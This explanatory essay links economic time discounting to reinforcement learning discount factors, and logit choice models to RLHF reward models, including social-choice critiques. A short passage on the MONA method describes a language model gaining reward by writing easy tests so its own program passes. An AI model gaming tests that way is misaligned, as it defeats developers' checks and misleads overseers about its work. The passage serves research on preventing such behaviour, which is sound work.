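In his thought experiment, someone receives a sum of money, earns interest on whatever they haven't spent, and chooses how to spread the spending over time. If they maximise a discounted sum of utility, marginal utility falls each year by the interest rate minus the discount rate. If these rates are 5 and 3 per cent, and the person's spending rises by 1 per cent a year, then 1 per cent more spending lowers marginal utility by 2 per cent, which is CRRA utility with γ = 2. To find the discount rate, the experimenter could vary the interest rate until the person spent the same amount every year, since the two rates would then be equal.

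The method works only if people discount in some known, regular way, and Samuelson assumed a constant rate "for simplicity". He called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of utility discounted this way. He also disavowed "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept".

Economists adopted Samuelson's model almost at once anyway, both to describe behaviour and to evaluate public policy. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, rather than to evidence. Earlier economists had explained saving by several motives, including self-restraint, concern for one's heirs and the uncertainty of life, which John Rae used in 1834 to explain why sailors and soldiers are "prodigals". Samuelson's model combined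 all of these into a single discount rate.

A fixed discount rate describes people's choices poorly. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. People also discount gains more than losses and small sums more than large ones. It is less clear that rates keep falling beyond a year. When Frederick and colleagues left out studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no decline with delay in the rest.

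### Plans that people don't keep

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. If they still prefer the immediate $100 in 30 days' time, they will abandon their plan to wait for the $110. Robert Strotz analysed this problem in 1955. Someone who foresees the change of mind can bind themselves in advance, for instance by locking up their savings, or can choose the best plan among those they will follow.

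A constant discount rate avoids the problem, provided the person keeps using the same rate. This is probably the best argument for a constant rate, but it doesn't help decide how high the rate should be. Ramsey's planner, who uses a constant rate of zero, would also stick to the plan.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason for a positive discount rate within one person's life. He argued that a person's hopes, plans and attachments change over the years, so their distant future self is in some ways like someone else, and it can't be irrational to care somewhat less about that self. This is a normative claim, and it doesn't suggest that the psychological connection weakens by the same percentage every year. It also doesn't seem to explain how people actually discount, since Frederick found no relation between people's discount rates and how similar they expected to be to their present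 selves in five years.

### Impatience from axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, approached the subject from the other end, by asking what a ranking of endless consumption programmes must be like if it satisfies a few simple postulates:

- *Continuity*: if two programmes are close enough to each other, their utilities are close too, as HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains.
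- *Sensitivity*: changing what people consume can change the utility of the programme.
- *Stationarity*: if two programmes begin with the same period, removing it and moving everything else forward does not change which is better.
- *Independence*: consumption in one period does not affect trade-offs between other periods.

These conditions imply impatience for broad classes of programmes. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the utility of a programme is a weighted sum of the utilities of its periods. Stationarity requires each weight to be the same multiple of the one before, so the weights are 1, β, β² and so on. β must be below 1, because otherwise adding the same small amount of utility to every period would raise the total by an infinite amount, which continuity rules out.

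According to Frederick and colleagues, Koopmans did not present the model as psychologically or morally plausible, but economists took his axioms as support for it. Koopmans conceded that independence was not very realistic. For example, someone who ate Italian food last night may well prefer Thai food tonight.

A follower of Ramsey would more likely reject continuity, which leads to impatience by defining a change as small whenever each generation gains only a little. Such a change is hardly small if it benefits every generation that will ever live.

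### Discounting goods and discounting well-being

Ramsey objected to discounting utility, which he distinguished from discounting money. Anyone who can lend at 5 per cent should regard £100 now and £105 next year as equally good, even if they care equally about both years.

Goods can also be worth less in the future because people will be richer. In the simplest case that Heal, in *Discounting*, considers,

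discount rate for goods = d + ηg

where d is the discount rate for utility, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. With CRRA utility, η is just γ. If γ is 2 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, goods should be discounted at 4 per cent even when d is zero. If consumption shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the rate becomes −2 per cent, and goods are worth more later than now.

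Discounting matters a great deal over long periods, as in climate policy. At 3 per cent a year, $100 a century from now is worth about $5 today. Someone could accept that figure because they expect people to be much richer by then, without thinking that those people matter less.

A zero discount rate for goods isn't a sign of fairness either. If an economy lives off a fixed stock of some resource, has logarithmic utility and discounts utility at 3 per cent a year, its best plan lowers consumption by about 3 per cent a year. People a century later therefore get a twentieth as much. Because they consume less, an extra unit adds more to their utility, by exactly enough to cancel the discount on that utility, so the plan discounts goods at zero. Heal concludes that economists cannot avoid choosing a discount rate for utility by talking about the rate for goods instead.

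The effect of discounting an AI system's reward depends on what the reward measures. Discounting at the interest rate is ordinary accounting for an agent that manages investments and is rewarded for the money it earns. But if an agent allocates hospital beds and is rewarded for the number of patients who recover, the same rate makes next year's patients count for less than this year's.

### Finite sums and shrinking errors

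One reason to discount rewards in reinforcement learning is to keep their total finite. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever has an infinite total, and so does one that earns 2. With a discount factor β, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − β), so when β is 0.99 the two totals are 100 and 200.

It also helps algorithms to find the best behaviour. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and acts as well as possible. If V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a there, and s′ is the next state, then

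V(s) = the highest, over all actions, of [r(s, a) + β × the average of V(s′)]

This is the *Bellman equation*. An algorithm called *value iteration* starts with a guess for every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side, takes the results as new guesses and repeats. The guesses approach the true values for the following reason:

1. Take any two sets of guesses that differ by at most D in every state.
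2. For a given action, the immediate reward is the same under both sets, and the averages over next states differ by at most D. After multiplication by β, the action's two scores differ by at most βD.
3. If this is true of every action, the highest scores also differ by at most βD.
4. The true values satisfy the equation, so an update leaves them unchanged. Each update therefore cuts the largest error to at most β times its previous size.

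Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses a bus engine as an example. Keeping an engine with low mileage earns 1 per period, and half the time the engine moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2. Replacing either costs 0.5 and returns the bus to low mileage. With β = 0.9, the true values are 5.34 for low mileage and 4.31 for high mileage, and the best policy replaces the engine when mileage is high. Starting from zero, value iteration gives:

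| Updates | Value at low mileage | Value at high mileage | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 4.34 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 3.91 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 0.89 | 3.47 |

Sixty updates are enough to bring the error below 0.01. If the discount factor β were 1, the argument would guarantee only that the errors don't grow. Tasks that are certain to end, such as board games, don't need discounting, because their totals are finite.

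The guarantee is stronger when the discount factor β is lower. Cutting the largest error a hundredfold takes at most 44 updates when β is 0.9, but can take 459 when it is 0.99. Engineers therefore have a computational reason to give future rewards less weight. The proof doesn't cover modern systems that learn from samples and approximate the values with neural networks, as they mostly do.

### How much came from economics?

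The formula is the same as Samuelson's, but it reached AI mainly through operations research. Richard Bellman's 1957 book on *dynamic programming*, a method that solves a long problem as a series of one-step problems, dealt with inventories, scheduling and gold mining. David Blackwell proved in 1965 that discounting makes the method's updates converge. For a firm deciding when to replace a machine, future money is worth less because the firm could earn interest in the meantime, so discounting it requires no theory of human impatience.

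Not everyone in this tradition discounted future rewards. In 1960 Ronald Howard published a method that maximised the average reward per period in problems of indefinite length, and applied it to taxi dispatch and car replacement. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, one of the first to learn by playing itself, had no discount factor in its learning rule.

According to Rawat, economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, which they try to estimate, while in reinforcement learning it is often a "user-chosen tuning parameter". The latter is a tractability assumption, and it is acceptable as long as the discount factor has little effect on what the agent does.

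### What a factor of 0.99 means

Often it makes a large difference. A factor of 0.99 sounds patient, but the reductions compound:

| Factor per step | Steps until a reward loses half its weight | Weight left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | practically none |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 37% |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an agent would choose one point now over 20,000 points after 1,000 steps. It would also accept a penalty of 20,000 points after 1,000 steps to gain one point now.

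How fast a fixed discount factor reduces a reward's weight in real time depends on how often the agent acts. With a factor of 0.99 and one step a second, a reward loses half its weight in 69 seconds. If an engineer upgrades the robot to act ten times a second and keeps the same factor, the reward loses half its weight in 7 seconds. The robot now discounts future rewards ten times as fast, although nobody's values have changed. To keep the old horizon, the engineer would have to raise the factor to about 0.999. An economist's rate of 3 per cent a year, applied once a second, corresponds to a factor of about 0.999999999.

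Small changes to the discount factor also matter when it is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by over 10 per cent. Hardly anyone has time preferences precise enough to choose between those two values.

One interpretation treats the discount factor as the probability that a task continues at each step, which an engineer can estimate by observing how long tasks last. If a task has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, whatever the agent does, the expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted total with a factor of 0.99. Rae made the same point about soldiers. But for a robot that acts ten times a second, a factor of 0.99 would mean that its tasks last ten seconds on average. And if some actions are more likely to end the task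 than others, a single fixed factor is wrong.

### Axioms for artificial agents

Pitis asked whether a rational agent has to use a fixed discount factor. His seven axioms concern *prospects*, each a starting state plus a policy for acting from then on. Bowling and colleagues use five axioms about histories of observations and actions. The two sets share four requirements, though Pitis words the first two differently.

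| Axiom | Used by | What it requires | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | both | Any two options are comparable, if only as equally good | Someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared |
| Transitivity | both | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Few people |
| Independence | both | Mixing both options with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order | A developer who sets a limit on average harm |
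| Continuity | both | Some gamble between the best and worst options balances the middle one | Anyone who gives one goal absolute priority |
| Irrelevance of unrealisable actions | Pitis | Policies that lead to identical behaviour are equally good | Someone who cares what an agent would have done in other circumstances |
| Dynamic consistency | Pitis | Plans for later keep their order once the agent has acted | Someone who plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100 |
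| Horizon continuity | Pitis | What the agent does after n steps stops mattering as n grows | Ramsey |
| Temporal indifference | Bowling and colleagues | An earlier step multiplies the gap between any two futures by a fixed number | Someone who wants Thai food because they had Italian yesterday |

A limit on harm can lead a developer to violate the independence axiom. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average rate of harm is at most 1 per cent. Policy P scores 5 for helpfulness and never does harm, while Q scores 10 and does harm 2 per cent of the time, so the developer chooses P. Now mix each of them half and half with a policy that always refuses, which scores 0 and does no harm. The mixture with Q scores 5 and does harm exactly 1 per cent of the time, so it is allowed, and the developer now prefers it to the mixture with P, which scores 2.5. Many people would consider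 a limit on harm sensible, so violating the axiom is not obviously irrational.

The first four axioms give every prospect or history a utility. In Pitis's framework, the next two then produce an equation much like Bellman's:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the average utility of what follows

Γ is a discount factor that can depend on the state and the action. Horizon continuity ensures that the overall effect in the long run is discounting. It also implies that if a best policy exists, at least one best policy always treats the same state in the same way.

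None of the seven axioms requires the discount factor Γ to be constant, or even to stay below 1 at every step. Earlier theorists had ruled out factors above 1 by requiring every imaginable sequence of events to have bounded utility, including one in which an agent repeats the same action forever. Pitis replies that many of these sequences are impossible. A chess program, for example, can't play the same pawn move forever, so its objective doesn't need to assign a utility to that sequence.

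His main example is a walk along a cliff with three parallel paths, where the walker can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back. He assigns a utility to walking each path forever and to several routes that switch between them. These utilities satisfy all seven axioms, but no fixed discount factor can reproduce them. With a factor of 0.9, fitting the rewards to the best routes ranks two of the paths in the wrong order.

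For any fixed discount factor β, some reward function gives the best behaviour its correct values. This function sets the reward for each action to its true utility minus β times the average utility of the best continuation. A perfect agent would then behave correctly, but real agents are imperfect, and using a fixed factor can still rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order. Calculating these rewards also requires the true utilities, and a designer who knew those could use them directly.

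The fifth axiom in Bowling and colleagues plays a similar role. Suppose a coin toss will give an agent either a wonderful future or a dull one, and one of them must begin with an hour's wait. An agent that doesn't discount should not care which one. If waiting multiplies the gap in value between the futures by 0.9, the discount factor for that step is 0.9. With this axiom, the reward for each step can depend on that step alone. The discount factor can still vary from step to step, so a constant factor is an additional assumption.

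Caution can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, and its designer strongly dislikes variation in the total. The agent should choose 1 if it received 0 and 0 if it received 1, so that the total is always 1. Because the best choice depends on the first result, no reward for the second step alone can produce this behavior. The designer could fix this by including the first result in the description of the second step.

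### Average reward

Howard's alternative, maximising the average reward per step, needs no discount factor. It can rank policies differently from a discounted sum. For example, one policy might earn 1 at every step, while another earns nothing for 500 steps and 2 per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first is worth 100 and the second about 1.3. The second is better by Howard's criterion because its long-run average is 2 per step, compared with 1 for the first.

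But no finite delay changes the average. The second policy would still rank higher if it earned nothing for the first billion steps, which no user would accept. Two policies that settle to the same average also rank equally, even if one of them wastes the first hour.

Bowling and colleagues deal with the wasted hour by comparing running totals. One policy is better than another if its total reward is eventually higher and stays higher. Economists call this the *overtaking* criterion, and Heal discusses it as a way to treat all generations equally. This criterion can't always rank two policies. If one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on while another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, the lead alternates between them forever.

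In 2019 Abhishek Naik and colleagues argued for average reward on other grounds. When an agent is too simple to treat every state separately, one policy may have a higher discounted value from some states and a lower one from others, so discounting alone doesn't determine which policy is best. An obvious solution is to average the discounted values over the states that each policy visits in the long run. Call this average v and the average reward per step m. Each value consists of one reward plus β times the next value, so v = m + βv, and

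v = m/(1 − β)

With a discount factor of β = 0.99, every policy's score is 100 times its average reward. Any other discount factor would rank the policies in the same order, so in this setting the factor affects how the agent learns but not which policy is best.

### Language models and the end of the episode

Developers often train language models without discounting. An answer or a task ends after a limited number of steps, so its total reward is finite. Algorithms such as GRPO also don't use the Bellman update. GRPO usually gives every token in an answer the same credit for the final score, however far the token is from the end.

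Discounting by the token would also have the odd effect of training the model to finish in fewer tokens. With a factor of 0.999, a correct answer would be worth 0.37 if the model finished after 1,000 tokens and 0.007 if it finished after 5,000. A developer who wants short answers can penalise length directly, and can then debate how much a shorter answer is worth.

For an agent that uses tools, a step could be a token, a tool call or a whole exchange with the user, and the effect of a given discount factor depends on which one is used. A task of 100 tool calls might contain 50,000 tokens. With a factor of 0.99 per tool call, a reward at the end keeps 37 per cent of its weight, but with 0.99 per token it keeps essentially none.

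Even with a discount factor of 1, an agent's objective covers only what happens before the episode ends. If a coding agent gets its reward when the tests pass, a bug that appears a month later has no effect on that reward. The end of the episode works like a discount factor of zero for everything after it, and developers usually put it where they can conveniently measure success.

Some researchers shorten the horizon on purpose. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA). It trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The step's actual later effects do not change that reward.

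MONA is meant to prevent multi-step plans for getting reward that the overseer would not understand or endorse. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the choice of tests when the program later passes, so the model can gain by writing easy tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends only on the overseer's approval, and the overseer is unlikely to approve easy ones.

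Developers restrict the agent's horizon in this way because of the behaviour it produces, not because the future matters less. They rely on the overseer to consider the future. The restriction reduces performance, since the agent has no incentive to learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. The agent also has no incentive of its own to avoid delayed harm. If the overseer approves a step that will corrupt a database next week, training will reinforce that step.

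## Learning one reward from many people's choices

Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same question. Most people find choosing easier than giving each answer a mark, but training needs numbers. Developers usually get them from the *Bradley-Terry model*. If answers i and j have scores r_i and r_j, the chance that a rater prefers i is

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

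where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as before. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent.

The model treats all the choices as if they came from one slightly inconsistent person. Economists have criticised its formula since 1960, and they have also criticised the practice of representing many people with one imaginary person.

### From choices to scores

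Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from the formula:

1. For each comparison, the model's probability for the choice that the rater actually made is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).
2. The best scores make the whole set of choices as probable as possible, so training should maximise the product of these probabilities.
3. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise.

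The loss for one comparison is therefore

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point, which was a problem for the Inada Reward Transformation, is arbitrary here.

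Slightly raising an answer's score changes the total loss in proportion to the number of wins the model predicts for that answer minus its actual number of wins. If each answer can take any score, the best fit makes predicted and actual wins equal for every answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used the model to rate chess players in 1929.

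### Statistics, psychology and economics

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a more general version from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a strength, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

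Daniel McFadden brought the formula into economics in the 1970s, as the *logit* model. Suppose each option's utility to a person is a score plus a random term, and the person picks the option with the highest utility. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking option i is

e^(r_i) / (the sum of e^(r) over all the options)

Modelers assume the Gumbel distribution because it makes the calculations tractable. Normally distributed random terms, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone used in the 1920s, seem at least as natural. With many options, however, they produce probabilities that have no simple formula, and computers in the 1970s were slow at approximating them. The logit formula fits on one line, and its likelihood has no local maximum below the global one, so a computer can find the best fit by repeatedly adjusting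 the parameters to raise the likelihood.

Rawat points out that a reward model is a binary logit, and traces a line from McFadden through economists' models of repeated choice to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula reached AI more directly through statistics and psychology. When Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons in 2017, they credited it to Bradley and Terry and to the psychologists Luce and Roger Shepard.

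### The red bus and the blue bus

Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book gave a counterexample to Luce's axiom. In it, a listener chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony three times out of five. A second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, is exactly as attractive to the listener as the first. If all three are on offer, the axiom requires the odds to be 3 to 2 to 2. The listener would then choose Beethoven four times in seven, despite preferring Debussy when only one recording of each is available.

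Economists usually illustrate this with buses. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then paints half its buses red, and no commuter cares about the colour.

| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, according to logit | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, in reality | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. If some of the buses are painted blue and counted as a separate option, the logit model predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus. Economists call the property behind this prediction *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It comes from the assumption that the random terms in the options' utilities are independent, which can't be right here, because whatever makes someone like the red bus today also makes them like the blue one.

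Jerry Hausman and McFadden published a test for the problem in 1984. An economist fits the model to all the options, then fits it again after removing some options and the people who chose them. If the property holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

Economists also built models that avoid the problem. A *nested logit* groups similar options. If the buses form one group, the predicted share of drivers in the example is 1/(1 + 2^λ), where λ measures how different the buses are. The share is 33 per cent when λ is 1, 41 per cent when λ is 0.5, and approaches 50 per cent as λ approaches zero. A *mixed logit* lets tastes vary between people and averages the logit formula over them. If half the town loves cars and the other half loves buses, the red bus takes its passengers almost entirely from the blue one. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that mixed logits can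 approximate any model in which people maximise a partly random utility. However, the average has no simple formula, so economists have to simulate it.

### What carries over to pairs

A rater who sees only two answers can't split their choice between duplicates, so the bus problem doesn't arise within a single comparison. Hausman and McFadden's test doesn't apply directly either, because it needs choices from sets of different sizes. Both become relevant if raters pick the best of several answers, or rank them, and the developer fits the *Plackett-Luce* model, which extends the same formula to rankings.

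Similarity causes a different problem in pairwise comparisons. Odds multiply under Bradley-Terry, so if A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 9 to 1. Suppose raters split evenly between answer X and a quite different answer Z, and someone corrects a spelling mistake in X. Perhaps 95 per cent of raters prefer the corrected version to the original. Bradley-Terry cannot distinguish a small improvement that nearly everyone notices from a large one, so it implies that 95 per cent also prefer the corrected version to Z, when the true figure is probably just over 50.

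Duplicates also matter when they enter the data as a whole. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 40 per cent prefer B to A, and nobody makes mistakes. The fitted model puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Now add B′, a slightly worse copy of B, which every rater places just below B:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
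| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Because the fit matches each answer's wins, B now scores highest, 0.31 above A. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B. (Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting uses the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition on group rankings, and this example violates Arrow's condition too.)

Many language model answers are near-copies that paraphrase one another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies and propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the data. In a small test that used one question and language models as raters, adding near-copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones. The developer must decide how to measure resemblance, much as an economist using a nested logit must decide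 which options belong together.

### One imaginary rater

Differences between people cause the same problems in reward learning as in economics. In 1992 Alan Kirman criticized macroeconomists' use of a representative agent, arguing that a group of sensible people need not behave like any one sensible person. Even when it does, the representative agent may react to a new policy differently from the group, and may prefer one of two situations when everyone in the group prefers the other.

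A reward model trained on pooled choices is a representative agent in this sense. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call it a "mythical user". If, among the raters who split 60 to 40, the majority prefer A by 1 unit of utility and the minority prefer B by 3, average utility is higher for B by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

If raters always choose the answer they prefer, the data show only that A wins 60 per cent of the time, so the fitted model favours A by 0.41. If instead each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own, members of the majority choose A 73.1 per cent of the time and members of the minority choose it 4.7 per cent of the time. A's overall win rate is

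0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.458

and the fitted model favours B by ln(0.542/0.458), or 0.17.

People's mistakes improve the result. Those who care only a little choose wrongly more often, so their error rate indicates how much they care. But the logistic curve flattens, so a preference three times as strong moves the choice probability only about twice as far from 50 per cent, and still stronger preferences move it little further. If the minority preferred B by 30 units instead of 3, B's average utility would be 11.4 higher than A's, but its lead in the fitted reward would rise only to 0.25.

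The example also assumes that one person's unit of utility is comparable with another's, as Harsanyi's sum does. In the noisy version, the data show how consistently people choose, which doesn't determine how strong their preferences are. A tired rater with strong views and an alert rater with mild ones can make the same choices.

A better method can't recover the average either, because these noisy data would look exactly the same if every rater preferred B by 0.17. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any method, there are two types of rater whose average rewards it gets wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited data.

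### Borda's rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under their assumptions, a model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. This is the *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower.

In the fitted model, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins against the same field, so the scores rank the answers by win rate. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

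Borda's order agrees with the order of average utility if the differences between raters add the same kind of random variation to every answer. It can disagree badly when a few people care much more than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most users come from well-off families, and information about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for poorer students, is a minor nuisance to them. For poorer students, that information may decide whether they can go at all. If 70 per cent of users prefer to leave the information out by 1 unit and 30 per cent want it by 30 units, noisy choices still favour leaving it out by 0.05, although average utility favours including it by 8.3.

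Ignoring how strong people's preferences are has some merit, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### When every rater prefers the other answer

Kirman's worst case can also happen to a reward model. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. In the paper's example, with invented names for the features, 60 per cent of raters value detail and clarity equally, and 40 per cent care only about having less detail.

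| Answer | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′, nearly the same as C | −0.01 | 0.02 |

A and B also have near-copies, which keep the example balanced. The groups disagree about every pair among A, B and C, and the best compromise gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and clarity almost none. C′ therefore scores about 0.003 less than C. Yet both groups prefer C′, the first because it gains more in clarity than it loses in detail, and the second because it has less detail.

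The model gets a unanimous choice wrong because it has only two weights, and training sets them to fit the large disagreements. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind with a convex loss can fail in the same way, and can also reverse a consistent set of majority preferences. A model that can give each answer any score always ranks a unanimously preferred answer higher, but it can still contradict a majority, as it did when B′ was added to the data.

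Real reward models are neural networks, which are far more flexible than a weighted sum. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that flexibility alone doesn't guarantee that the learned reward respects unanimity. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two with suitable limits on their weights, some set of comparisons still produces a violation. Weighted sums do respect unanimity if the comparisons, treated as vectors in feature space, are equally long and point evenly in all directions, but no ordinary dataset meets this condition.

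These results prove that bad datasets exist but give little evidence of how common they are, and large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously. The failure is more worrying when the "raters" are a handful of principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as Hollender and Kraiczy suggest, because an answer that is worse on every principle could get the higher reward.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

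Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume that users choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, with their utilities multiplied by β. The larger β is, the more reliably users choose the answer with the higher utility.

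Unlike standard RLHF, *Nash learning from human feedback* does not use scores. It looks for a way of answering that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it can choose among all three at random.

The table turns their bounds into the share of the best average utility that each method is sure to deliver, with unlimited data and no penalty for drifting from the starting model:

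| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | at least 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | at least 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | at least 4% |

When each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee more than the Nash column. The proof uses a small minority who love one answer and a large majority who very slightly prefer everything else, in proportions that make every comparison a tie. The loved answer is much better on average, but nothing in the data identifies it. Standard RLHF may do better than its column suggests, but for large β its worst case is still at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's.

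With the penalty for drift, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use, most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted reward is accurate for that answer at the expense of the two answers the chatbot really has to choose between. The result seems less alarming for developers who ask raters to compare the starting model's own answers, as many do, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case.

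### Do the alternatives work better?

Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee, but that doesn't show it would make a typical chatbot better. Nash learning doesn't help with the 60–40 example, because with only two answers it picks whichever wins more often, as Bradley-Terry does.

Mixture models, the counterpart of the mixed logit, are used to look for groups of raters with different tastes and fit a score for each. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result that pairwise choices can't reveal the groups, and that raters would have to rank at least three answers. Procaccia and colleagues cite more hopeful results for cases with enough different answers. Developers can avoid the problem by recording who made each choice, but many datasets lack this information.

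Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cheaper fix, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They trained it on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then measured how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot:

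| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range made the results worse until the researchers also judged each answer by the low end of its range. This caution is a value judgement, and it suits this case because the disagreement was about harm. It would suit the Pell Grant case less well, because there the low end comes from students who find the information a nuisance. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

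*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that also predicts a distribution, over a fixed scale of ratings, and reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier reward models. The comparison is hard to interpret because the models differ in more than their formula. The new method's best version, built on Qwen2.5-32B, averages 74.2 on four benchmarks, while a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from a different model family averages 68.6. But the Bradley-Terry model scores 68.3 on the benchmark of human preferences, where no version of the new method scores above 65.3.

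The same paper tests richer feedback by adding labels that mark answers as good, normal or bad. With the base model held fixed, the labels changed the four-benchmark average by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. They may still be useful because, unlike comparisons, they give information about an answer's absolute quality.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, address the voting failures by penalising a weighted-sum reward for each unanimous or majority preference that it gets wrong. On a dataset that records each rater's choices separately, their method made 16 per cent fewer such errors than a linear Bradley-Terry model, though that model is simpler than the reward models that developers use.

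The case against Bradley-Terry is much stronger in theory than in benchmark results. This may be partly because most benchmarks have one correct choice for each pair, so they can't measure whether a method handles disagreement better.

### A useful approximation

Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well in RLHF". This defence is fair where raters mostly agree, and economists have made it too. McFadden's group used logit models to forecast what share of commuters would take San Francisco's new rail system. Their forecast was close to the actual figure of about 6 per cent, while the official forecast was 15 per cent.

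A developer also needs less from a reward model than an economist needs from a measure of welfare. To pick the best of ten answers, the model only has to score the right one highest, and the sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter. The Borda ranking will often be good enough for that.

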